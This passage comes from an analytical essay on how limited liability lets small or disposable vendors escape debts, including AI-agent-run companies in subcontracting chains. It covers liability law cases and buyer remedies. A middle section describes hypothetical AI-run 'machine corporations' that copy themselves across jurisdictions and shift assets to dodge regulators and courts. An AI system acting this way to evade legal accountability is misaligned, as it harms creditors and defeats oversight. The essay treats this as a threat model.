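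This is good evidence against a general flight from liability among public companies, but it is much weaker on subsidiaries. Compustat combines a parent's accounts with those of its subsidiaries, so a company that moved all its dangerous work into an empty subsidiary would look the same in the data. White tried to fill this gap by examining 22 randomly chosen companies in risky industries, and found no significant rise in their number of subsidiaries. But a company can put more risk into the subsidiaries it already has. He also pointed to prominent companies that paid for their subsidiaries' disasters, such as Union Carbide after the Bhopal gas leak, though those companies had reputations to protect.

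White expected private companies to behave much the same way, though he had no data on them. He also thought they mattered less, because few of them could do enough damage to create a significant social problem. That may be right for society as a whole, but a private company with $40,000 can easily cause a $1 million billing error, which could ruin the buyer.

Both sides of this debate were concerned with involuntary creditors, such as people hurt in accidents or neighbours of a polluted site. LoPucki excluded contracts from his prediction because the parties can protect themselves in advance. A bank that lends to a small company routinely makes the owners personally guarantee the loan, so limited liability protects them from an accident victim but not from the bank.

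Customers are not always as careful as banks. LoPucki noted that some people who sign contracts rely on their right to sue, then discover that the other side cannot pay and that others who seemed to be running the same risk had protected themselves. He cited a 1993 article in *Texas Lawyer* which claimed that about 60% of the state's lawyers in private practice had no malpractice insurance, and that most of the uninsured lawyers lacked the money or the inclination to compensate clients they harmed. The article argued for compulsory insurance, so its figures deserve some caution, but the victims it describes are paying customers. The buyer in the billing example can ask its first vendor for a guarantee, as a bank would, but it has no contract with the second subcontractor, so its position there is closer to that of the bystander on a New York pavement.

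### Dangerous work and small firms

White's figures could also miss firms that contract out their dangerous work. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*). Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby, and both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

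One case cannot show how common this was, or even that Allied acted to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a pattern across the US economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, where disease may appear decades after exposure, which gives an owner time to take out profits and close the company before anyone sues. They used regressions to relate the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when American liability law became tougher, to the hazards of each industry. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies passing risky work to small ones.

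This is a large effect, but the study observed new firms, not why they were started. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that tougher liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay in full. If it raises the cost of an extra unit of output more than the average cost, each firm does best by producing less, and new firms may supply the difference. The rise in small firms could therefore have come from companies that pay for all the harm they do. Oil companies, by contrast, seem to have brought more of their operations in-house as liability for spills increased, possibly because they needed closer control over safety (Brooks 2002, cited in Che and Spier).

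In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin tested the idea with reports of chemical spills instead of company counts. The reports covered each US state from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for polluters rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison of states is misleading because those with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Once they allowed for this, strict liability appeared to make spills less severe. They also found signs that firms were passing riskier processes to smaller companies, and thought the practice widespread. Another version of the paper is more guarded, suggesting that small firms may have specialised in riskier work without necessarily becoming more numerous. This reading seems safer, because state totals don't show whether a process moved from one company to another.

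The people at risk in these studies were mostly workers and neighbours. The firm that hired the small company was its customer, and in the Kepone case the customer was the party with money. In a chain of vendors, by contrast, the small company's mistake harms the buyer at the top.

### What subsidiaries did when their parents were safer

The best evidence on care comes from a court ruling that changed who would pay for pollution in only some parts of the United States. Under the 1980 federal law known as Superfund, the EPA can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for those on its priority list. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the EPA may try to collect from the parent company. Some federal appeals courts had allowed this if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court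 rejected those tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly operated the polluting facility.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a general decline in one company or a change in demand for one chemical should not distort the result.

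Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They did not detectably increase production or employment. They made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, but their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as Shavell's model would predict, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors also seem to have recognized the value of the protection, since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

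This evidence is more convincing than the studies of small firms because the plants did not choose which court's rules applied to them when the ruling came, and because Akey and Appel could observe a precaution disappearing, not just more harm. A rise of 5–9% is far from the collapse in care that the simple model predicts for the $40,000 company, but these subsidiaries still had assets of their own to lose, and regulators still watched them. No agency like the EPA collects figures on a billing subcontractor's mistakes, so its owner might respond more strongly, though no comparable study of such companies exists.

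The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a much larger number from a later study of chemical companies, a 39% increase in the degree of toxic emissions with each extra layer of corporate hierarchy. This is an association, and causation could run in either direction, since a company with dirtier plants has more reason to distance itself from them with extra layers. In both studies, the people harmed by the pollution are mostly strangers to the firm.

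### Trucking companies that reopen under new names

A subsidiary usually stays in business after a claim, but some owners find it cheaper to close a company with a bad record and open another. In American road haulage, regulators call these replacement companies "chameleon" carriers. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to count them in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). It searched registration records for new applicants whose details matched those of an earlier carrier that had a motive to start again, such as a history of safety violations. It found 1,136 such applicants in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Of the applicants with these signs, 18% were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

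The figures suggest that a new name let many bad operators keep working when their record should have stopped them, but the threefold difference does not mean that reopening made anyone drive worse. The auditors selected carriers partly for their bad histories, and those carriers would probably have crashed more often under their old names too. A reopened company may also have more trucks on the road in its first year than a truly new one. A match in the records is only a sign of reopening, since a son who takes over his father's yard and telephone number could produce one honestly.

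Most of these owners were probably trying to escape the safety regulator more than the courts. Interstate hauliers must carry liability insurance, so a crash victim may be able to claim from an insurer even if the company no longer exists. But the method would work equally well against customers who check reviews or past lawsuits, because both are recorded under the old name.

Most of the companies were freight carriers, and the people they put at risk were largely other road users, but customers have died too. In 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people, and the company running the bus was a reincarnation of one the regulator had ordered off the road. The regulator then began to vet new bus companies and household movers, whose customers are members of the public. These two groups made up only about 2% of new applicants, and freight companies could still register without being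 vetted.

### An AI company that could no longer pay

A company can also lose the ability to pay without anybody planning it. Character.AI ran an AI companion service, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. Several families sued it over harm to children who used the service, including some deaths. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of these cases on undisclosed terms. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

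In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, but the bid still needed the court's approval. The company announced that the service will keep running and that the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

The company was selling the platform under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. A buyer in such a sale normally takes the business free of the seller's old debts. Claims for past harm stay with the old company and can be paid only from what it has left, including the sale price and any insurance that covers them. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy come first. A settlement that the company had agreed to but not paid would usually be an unsecured claim. In December the sale was still awaiting approval and the court had not yet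 divided the proceeds, so any family still owed money could not know how much Character.AI would pay. A family that also has a claim against Google has a defendant that can pay.

As in LoPucki's account, the business continued under a new owner and the claims were left behind, but that is not evidence of a scheme. Companies fail for many reasons, and a sale in bankruptcy is an ordinary way to raise money for creditors. The children were customers, but they could not have bargained for a guarantee. Even a commercial buyer that had looked into the company at its peak could have misjudged it, because the $1 billion valuation was only investors' estimate of what the shares were worth, and claimants could not collect that amount after the estimate fell.

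## What AI agents make cheaper for a disposable vendor, and what they do not

American hauliers were closing companies and reopening them under new names long before AI agents were available. Forming a company has been cheap for decades, so it is reasonable to doubt that agents change much. Their effect depends on what an owner has to replace after abandoning a company. Besides registration, the new company needs people or software to do the work, equipment and computing, a bank account, and a reason for buyers to trust it.

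### Registration was already cheap

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, reported that an owner could form a company for as little as $70 in some places, such as Arizona, with ordinary processing. Others offered formation within an hour, such as Delaware, which charged $1,000 for that service. Fees may have risen since, but they could double several times and still matter little to an owner who stands to escape a $960,000 debt.

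Some owners can create another legal entity without filing again. Delaware lets a limited liability company (LLC) divide itself into "series", each with its own property and debts. The law professor Shawn Bayern suggests that the main purpose of series may be to create many legal entities without going back to the government each time (*The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, 2017).

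Owners could also hide their identities cheaply. According to LoPucki, most American states let people form companies without saying who owned them, so the states had no names to give to the police. Congress later passed a law requiring many companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. An owner can use all of these arrangements without AI, so the sceptic is right about registration.

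### Staff that an owner can copy

A registered company needs workers to convert billing records. When a firm staffed by people closes, its owner has to persuade its staff to move to the new company. They may refuse or ask for more money, and they know why the old company closed. In an AI-run company, the workers are software, and the owner can copy that software, with the instructions and tests they wrote for it, into a new company in minutes.

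LoPucki saw ease of duplication as one of the main differences between companies run by people and companies run by algorithms. Someone who wants to duplicate a human-run company must either recruit new people to run the copy, which is slow and risky, or put the same person in charge of both, which gives a court a reason to treat the two as one. Software removes the need to recruit, but it may not avoid the second problem, since a court could also question whether two companies are separate if they run the same program for the same owner.

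In 2018 copying a company like this was mostly theoretical, because software that could do skilled work was so expensive. LoPucki thought a computer costing a few hundred dollars might run a chain of vending machines. For a complicated business he looked to Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which had cost an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion to develop. A machine able to run a modified copy would have cost another $500,000 to $1 million. An owner in 2026 avoids both expenses. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw, free agent software that anyone can run on their own computer with any AI model they like. The models are either free to download or priced by use.

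*How to Count AIs*, from early 2026, reported that AI systems could complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Agents have improved since then and now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company that opened this morning and employs nobody can therefore plausibly offer to check converted billing records this afternoon. Agents alone would not be enough if the job needed a professional licence or somebody on site, though the company could pay a person to go to the site.

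Chameleon hauliers had to bring their lorries and drivers to the new company or find new ones, but an AI-run vendor needs little equipment of its own because it can rent computing by the hour. The rent may be high, and Pearson expects agents to bid up the price as they compete for computing. But the old company was paying the same rent, so a high price makes the business more expensive to run but not to restart. Renting also leaves a buyer who wins in court with no computers to seize.

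### Accounts that lead back to a person

Software cannot legally own money, so an agent needs a company to trade openly, and the company needs somewhere to receive payments. Banks must check who their customers are, and AI does not remove that requirement. *How to Count AIs* describes such rules as a way of tying transactions to identifiable people.

Identity checks give a buyer only limited help. The bank learns who opened the account, but the buyer may need a court order to find out. Passing the check also doesn't make anybody liable for the company's debts, and an owner who passed it for the first company can usually pass it again for the second. In the model, identity checks raise the chance that the buyer finds the vendor, but they don't add to the $40,000 the buyer will find there. The person named on the form may also not be in charge. Pearson points out that an agent able to pay a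 person for hardware could also pay someone to open an account and serve as its legal and financial shield.

Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets software do business for itself, without a bank or an owner behind it. Pearson doubts that such money is as useful as it looks, because an agent that holds its wealth outside the banking system will struggle to buy property or enforce a contract, and sellers of computing and electricity mostly want ordinary money. A subcontractor that invoices other businesses probably has a bank account too. Those without one are likely to be the vendors most determined to avoid their debts, since they can use stolen credentials, their own hardware or suppliers who don't vet customers.

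| What a replacement company needs | What AI agents change | Whether it leads to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Very little, since it was already cheap | Often not, in the United States |
| Skilled staff | A great deal, since the owner copies the software | No, and there are no former employees to ask |
| Equipment | Little is needed for office work; physical work still needs it | Only if the company owns some |
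| Bank and payment accounts | Very little | Usually, though the name may be a front |
| Computing | Rented, at the same cost under either name | Sometimes, through the supplier's records |
| Access to models | Available to a new company at once | Not if the model runs on private hardware |
| Trading record | Software cannot copy it, but can build a new one faster | Only to the company's name |

Skilled staff used to be the main expense of a business that sells expertise. Now that AI agents have nearly eliminated that cost, the trading record may be the only valuable thing an owner loses by abandoning the company.

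### What a vendor loses with its name

A vendor with satisfied customers expects more work from them, and it will lose that work if they hear about a serious failure, even if nobody sues and the vendor has little money. A good reputation can therefore make a vendor careful about losses far larger than its assets.

Suppose the company with $40,000 in assets also expects future profits worth $210,000 today, and would lose both its assets and those profits in a $1 million failure. It has $250,000 to lose, so under strict liability it spends $4,000 on care, like the earlier vendor with $250,000 in assets. The buyer still collects only $40,000 after a failure, but the chance of failure is 2%, compared with 5% for a company with the same assets and no future profits to lose.

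Now suppose the owner can spend $2,000 to copy the software into a new company and win back the same amount of business. A failure then costs the owner the $40,000 in the old company and the $2,000 for the new one. With only $42,000 at stake, the vendor spends about $1,050 on care and fails about 4.9% of the time. The buyer's expected unpaid loss rises from $19,200 a job to about $46,800. The loss would be $48,000 if the vendor had no future profits, so a cheap restart removes nearly all the protection that the record gave.

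The result depends on the assumption that restarting costs $2,000. A new company usually has to win its customers' trust again, and the work it loses in the meantime is part of the cost of restarting. If restarting costs $50,000 in all, the vendor has $90,000 at stake, spends $2,000 on care and fails 3.3% of the time. If it costs $120,000, the vendor spends $3,000 on care and fails 2.5% of the time. The result therefore depends mostly on how buyers treat a company they have never heard of.

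Agents can also make care cheaper. They can write tests and check each other's work, and an owner who copies the company also copies the tests. If the same care cost half as much, the vendor with $42,000 at stake would buy more of it, and its risk would fall from 4.9% to about 3.5%. But to get back to 2%, the price of care would have to fall to about a sixth of its original level. That is possible for automated tests, but less so for an experienced accountant's time.

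Cheap copying could also reduce the $210,000. If anyone can set up an equally skilled rival in a day, competition will push prices down towards costs, and an established vendor will expect less profit from staying in business. A vendor that earns almost nothing from its reputation has little reason to protect it, even if it has no plans to restart.

### When new names are free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what happens when people on the early internet can drop a name with a bad reputation and take a new one for free. They cite a woman who was thrown out of a chat room for people with eating disorders after inventing her story, then turned up in a group for survivors of sexual abuse. On eBay, a seller's ratings carried over after an official change of name, but the seller could lose them by registering again with a new email address.

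In each round of the model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for good, and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can easily deter cheating by trusting newcomers and refusing for one round to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can collect the payoff of 2, return as a newcomer and be trusted again.

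Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players sometimes cheat them and they put up with it. A player who cheats still gains an extra 1 straight away, but then has to start again and pay the dues a second time. In a large population with few mistakes, established players have to cheat newcomers with probability

1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), this is about 58%. Honest newcomers suffer as well, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The loss, as a share of what full cooperation would produce, is α/(2 − α), or about 5% here. If a quarter left each round, it would be about 14%.

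Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than making newcomers pay dues. A less harsh arrangement would be for all players to trust newcomers, on the understanding that everybody will stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. That would work perfectly until a player cheated by mistake.

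For a vendor, the dues might be lower prices, smaller jobs or a long wait for payment. New sellers on eBay may have to accept less for their goods, and when people traded Magic playing cards, the trader without a reputation had to send the cards first. In the billing example, the dues would have to be about $210,000 to restore the 2% failure rate. Honest new companies would have to pay them too, and many would choose not to enter the market. The loss in the model also grows as players come and go more quickly, so it would be larger if AI-run companies turn out to be short-lived.

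None of this works unless the buyer notices that a vendor is new. In Friedman and Resnick's model, every player sees every record, but the buyer in the billing example never chose the second subcontractor. An automated auction that selects only on price could make things worse, because a newcomer that charges less while it builds a record will win more of the work. A buyer several links up the chain may then end up with one untested company after another.

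Agents also make it easier to produce a record that looks good. A vendor that finishes hundreds of small jobs in a week could collect hundreds of good ratings before it takes a job that could cost a customer $1 million. Sister companies could hire and praise each other. An old name with an excellent record may also have a new owner. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis on markets in which owners sell their names. A count of ratings is therefore weak evidence. Years of trading, or a large investment that the owner would lose by leaving, would be harder to fake.

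Buyers may also stop asking for a track record because they no longer need one to judge a vendor's skill. A new company that runs a well-known AI model can borrow the model's reputation for skill, and a sample job may show that the company is as capable as one ten years old. But Friedman and Resnick were interested in reputation as a motive for behaving well, and a skilled vendor can still be careless. Buyers who hire a newcomer at full price because it is competent also exempt it from the dues it would otherwise owe as a newcomer.

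Charging for each new name would replace the dues with a fee. Unlike mistreating newcomers, a fee wastes nothing in itself, but it is hard to set because one large enough to deter a rich player keeps poor ones out. Registration fees already work this way in principle, but a $70 fee is unlikely to deter anyone trying to escape a $1 million claim.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given market. A trusted intermediary would issue it, and encryption could stop even the intermediary from learning which name belonged to whom. Players would distrust anyone who traded under an ordinary name, so honest players would choose the once-only name and could be trusted from the start. A version for vendors would have to attach the name to the owner rather than to the company, because one owner can form any number of companies. Some proposals for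 registering AI-run companies would come close to this.

### Companies with software in charge

In all these examples the company has an owner who decides to abandon it. Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing law allows a company with no human owner. The founder sets up an LLC whose agreement requires it to do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws.

An LLC normally needs at least one member (owner). Under a model law written for the American states, it must close after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern's 2017 article describes a way around this requirement. The founder creates two LLCs with the same agreement, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, and no person owns either. Only one state has to allow this, because other states generally leave a company's internal arrangements to the state where it was formed.

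Lawyers disagree about how far this works. Matthew Scherer, whom LoPucki cites, argues that an LLC without members can exist only briefly under the New York and model laws. LoPucki also has doubts about companies with no members, but he accepts the version with two LLCs. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) examines whether this reading of the statutes is right.

LoPucki tried part of it himself by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document said that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter, and LoPucki concluded that Delaware does not require a human being to take part in managing a corporation. But the acceptance of the filing does not settle how a court would rule if someone with an unpaid claim objected.

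LoPucki called companies that an algorithm controls without human participation "algorithmic entities", and listed avoiding liability among the reasons for creating them. A founder who has given up control can say that the software chose the harmful act. The company could also copy itself into another jurisdiction and dissolve the original, or keep copies in several places so that a court order against one would not affect the others. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter a program.

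Bayern was much less worried. He argued that software can already do nearly everything such a company could do, if a single person or company is willing to cooperate with it. This seems right for a disposable vendor. An ordinary LLC already protects its owner from the $960,000, and the owner can take out the profits and change the software at any time. Someone who really gives up control can no longer do either. The founder could set up the program to keep sending them money, as LoPucki suggests, but then the buyer's lawyers would have payments to trace. The ownerless company is mainly useful to someone who fears being found more than losing control of the business.

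Pearson makes a similar point about agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or institution. A shell company with a traceable owner may also offer "no true defendant or ability to satisfy claims", even if its agent never escapes. The second subcontractor, with its $40,000, would fit that description without Bayern's legal engineering.

### The machine corporation

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute returned to these companies in *The Rights Monster*, published on 2 December 2026. Much of the paper argues that current AI systems should not count as legal persons. Hoel explains in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that companies worry them in particular because courts and legislatures have given companies many of the rights of people over the centuries, and an AI that runs a company would inherit those rights.

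In the main scenario of *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of "machine corporations" register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits organisations that run on software rules, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators go after one of them, the group challenges the action in court, moves any assets within reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many fake identities on a network, except that these identities are real companies with the right to sue.

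The New York taxi fleets also divided their assets among many companies. The difference here is that each further move would cost very little. Suppose the second subcontractor shifts its $40,000 to a sister company whenever the buyer gets close to collecting it, and the buyer spends $20,000 on lawyers each time it has to follow the money. After two moves, the buyer has spent as much as it could ever collect, while the subcontractor has spent $140 on the two new companies at LoPucki's 2018 price. Courts can undo some of these transfers, but only after someone pays for a lawsuit.

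The scenario is weaker where it depends on customers in rich countries. A vendor that serves American or European firms usually needs bank accounts that courts there can freeze, and the banks can refuse to deal with a group that behaves like this. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human.

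They also argue that a machine corporation will break the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a human manager also has to consider prison. This is a serious point about fraud, but it matters less for the billing example, because managers rarely go to prison for failing to test a data conversion properly.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a calmer view of AI-run corporations because governments can dissolve the companies they create. That power may reassure someone worried about losing control of a powerful AI, but it does little for a buyer with an unpaid claim, since the owner of a disposable company was going to abandon it anyway.

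*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a better case for optimism. It argues that the law always ties a company's responsibilities to identifiable people. In Australia, for example, an "officer" of a corporation can be anyone who takes part in its decisions or is able to affect its finances significantly. A person who funds an AI-run vendor and sets its instructions might well qualify, even if software is in charge on paper. However, officers are not automatically liable for their company's debts, so the buyer would still need another ground for making that person pay.

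### What has happened so far

Everything needed for a disposable AI-run vendor exists. Owners can form companies cheaply, agents can do skilled work, and, according to Pearson, thousands of people have already set OpenClaw agents loose. Governments are also considering companies with no human managers. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category for them in June 2026, and a draft Delaware bill that would let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee, as Markovic reports. At least four American states have banned legal personhood for AI, but such bans don't stop an ordinary company from letting software run it.

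The fleets of sister companies are still only predicted. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI-run vendor that closed to escape a buyer's claim and reopened under another name. Character.AI's bankruptcy is not an example, because people ran that company and a court was supervising the sale.

This offers little reassurance, because agents that can do a day's skilled work are very new and a firm that has lost money to a tiny subcontractor has little reason to publicise it. Auditors could look for chameleon hauliers only because a regulator held registration records for every haulier. No regulator appears to keep a similar list of AI-run vendors, and an owner who copies one into a new company has no yard or lorries that could link it to the old one.

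## What the buyer can claim at each link of the chain

The second subcontractor missed the $1 million fault, but the buyer has no contract with it. The buyer's contract is with the first vendor, which did not make the mistake. How much the buyer recovers therefore depends mainly on whether the first vendor has to pay for errors further down the chain and whether it has the money to do so.

### When the first vendor answers for its subcontractors

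The buyer's best claim is usually for breach of contract. If the first vendor promised that the new system would hold correct billing records, it has broken that promise, whoever did the work. An American company can usually pass its contractual duties to somebody else, but it still owes them to its customer. If the vendor promised only to take reasonable care, the buyer has to prove that somebody was careless. A vendor that promised only to find suitable subcontractors may owe nothing for their mistakes.

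A buyer with a vague contract may have to rely on negligence, which Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe as the usual standard for services under US law. Under vicarious liability, a company must often pay for the wrongs of its employees, but not for those of independent contractors. The buyer could still argue that the first vendor was careless in choosing or supervising the subcontractor. Gabison and Xian think the claim is more likely to concern supervision when an AI agent picks other agents to do part of the work. A vendor whose agent gave the work to the lowest bidder and never checked the result would have trouble defending either its choice or its supervision.

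The law of agency could spare the buyer from proving that the vendor was careless. Section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, covers subagents. Kolt explains that a subagent does work that an agent agreed to do for a principal, and that the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the buyer is the principal and the first vendor is its agent, the vendor is responsible for a subcontractor's carelessness even if it chose that subcontractor sensibly. The rule should apply again when the first subcontractor hires a second, so responsibility would pass up the chain one link at a time.

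An agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. A vendor that hired subcontractors without any sign of the buyer's consent may have broken its duties before anyone touched the records.

It is unsettled whether § 3.15 covers chains of AI-run vendors, partly because the Restatement allows only persons to be agents, and it counts companies as persons but not programs. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, rules out computer programs as agents even when they serve as intermediaries. If the first vendor gives the conversion to its own AI agent, the vendor has done the work with a tool, and there is no subagent. If it hires another company, that company can be a subagent even if it has no employees.

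The status of software therefore matters here mainly when nobody can tell whose tool the agent is. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on agency law, points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so rules written for one principal and one agent fit badly. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent and would not apply it directly to software.

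The bigger problem for the buyer is that the first vendor may not be an agent either. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A company that sells a finished conversion for a fixed price and decides how to do the work looks more like an ordinary supplier. The Restatement says that it is often unclear whether somebody is an agent, a subagent or a service provider who is neither, and that the same party can change roles during a deal.

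Vendors try to settle the question in advance in their contracts. OpenAI's standard services agreement, published in May 2025, describes OpenAI and its customer as independent contractors, not agents. This label helps the vendor but may not decide the case, because courts also look at how much control one party actually had. Kolt quotes another scholar, Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators of AI programs could escape liability by failing to control them, since a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts autonomously. Similarly, a first vendor that wanted to avoid vicarious liability would have reason to supervise its subcontractors less.

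Some buyers may let the first vendor's software hire subcontractors in the buyer's name. Each subcontractor then works directly for the buyer, and the vendor is not responsible for the subcontractor's conduct merely because the vendor's software hired it. The buyer gains a contract with a company that has $40,000 and may lose its claim against the company that has more. Under Section 2351 of California's Civil Code, a properly appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third persons for what the subagent does. A customer harmed by the subagent might therefore sue the buyer, which could owe the customer money.

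### Suing a subcontractor without a contract

The buyer would normally have to sue either subcontractor for negligence, and American courts are reluctant to allow this when the loss is purely financial. If a subcontractor's employee had set fire to the buyer's office, the buyer could sue for the damage without a contract, but undercharging customers causes no injury or property damage. Under the economic loss rule, a careless company generally owes no compensation to people or businesses that lose only money and have no contract with it. Courts worry that one careless act could otherwise create unlimited claims, and they expect businesses to protect themselves by contract. If a subcontractor had deleted the buyer's records, the buyer might argue that it lost property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

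There is an exception for suppliers of information. A company that carelessly gives wrong information in the course of business can be liable to a limited group of people it knows will rely on that information. The second subcontractor might be liable on this basis for reporting that the figures were correct, provided it knew the report was for the buyer or somebody in the buyer's position. But a company that won the job in an automated auction may know only which agent hired it.

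California's courts have both allowed and rejected claims against companies that had no contract with the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the state's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose late work had lost it business, although the contractor's agreement was with the restaurant's landlord. *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) is closer to the billing example. An employee claimed that a payroll company had miscalculated the wages her employer owed her. The court rejected her claims against the payroll company for negligence and under its contract with the employer, partly because she could recover the wages from the employer. A similar claim against the company in the middle would be of little use to a buyer if that company was insolvent.

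The buyer can enforce a subcontract only if the parties to it intended to give the buyer that right. Standard terms often rule this out, as OpenAI's do. England has a similar rule in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which companies there also routinely exclude.

In English law too, a careless company generally owes strangers nothing for purely financial loss unless it took on responsibility towards them. In *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), investors in the Lloyd's insurance market could sue the subagents who had managed their underwriting badly, even if they had no contract with the subagents. But Lord Goff added that a building owner could not ordinarily sue a subcontractor for such loss without a contract, because the parties had chosen to deal through a chain of contracts. A court would probably see a billing subcontractor as more like the building subcontractor than the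 Lloyd's subagents.

The EU has no general rule on whether a buyer can claim against a subcontractor with whom it has no contract, so national law applies. French law is unusually favourable to the buyer because a company that breaks its contract can be liable to an outsider who loses money as a result. The buyer could therefore rely on the second subcontractor's breach of its contract with the first. In 2024, however, France's highest civil court let the defendant in such a case rely on the liability limits in the contract it had broken. German law is closer to the English position, though German courts sometimes extend the protection of a contract to a third party. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but companies cannot claim under it, and it does not compensate purely financial loss.

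Even in France, the claim against the second subcontractor would bring in at most $40,000. A direct claim against the first subcontractor is worth more, if that company has money.

### Proving fault, and what AB 316 changes

In all these negligence claims, the buyer has to show who caused the loss. In the billing example this may be fairly easy, because one company introduced the error and another failed to notice it. Srinivasan (2026) describes a harder case, in which the harm comes from the way several companies' agents interact. Most such systems don't record the instructions and data that pass between agents at each step. Without that record, the buyer can hardly prove whose agent was at fault, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame.

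Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic about the law in general. He argues that tort law needs only targeted changes, and compares the uncertainty over causation to medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Courts have handled hard questions of causation before, but a malpractice claimant usually has medical records and a known doctor, while the buyer might not know which agents worked on its data.

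California's AB 316, which came into force in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Claimants could also use this law in the Hugging Face dispute.

The practical effect is probably small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Its example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, which ended with the airline paying about 812 Canadian dollars. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case. Business groups feared the ban would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the final law expressly allows it.

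In a chain of vendors, that exception matters more than the ban, because the first vendor can still blame its subcontractor even though it cannot blame its software. Suppose the buyer loses $1 million in a state where each negligent defendant pays only its own share, and a court finds the first vendor 20% at fault and the second subcontractor 80%. The buyer collects $200,000 from the first vendor but only $40,000 of the $800,000 that the second subcontractor owes. California law is better for the buyer, because defendants whose negligence together caused a financial loss can generally each be held liable for all of it.

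As worded, AB 316 takes the defence away from every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI in question. Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact, but the wording makes this gap look smaller than Srinivasan suggests. It is less clear whether a first vendor "used" the AI of a subcontractor two links away or merely bought a service from somebody who did.

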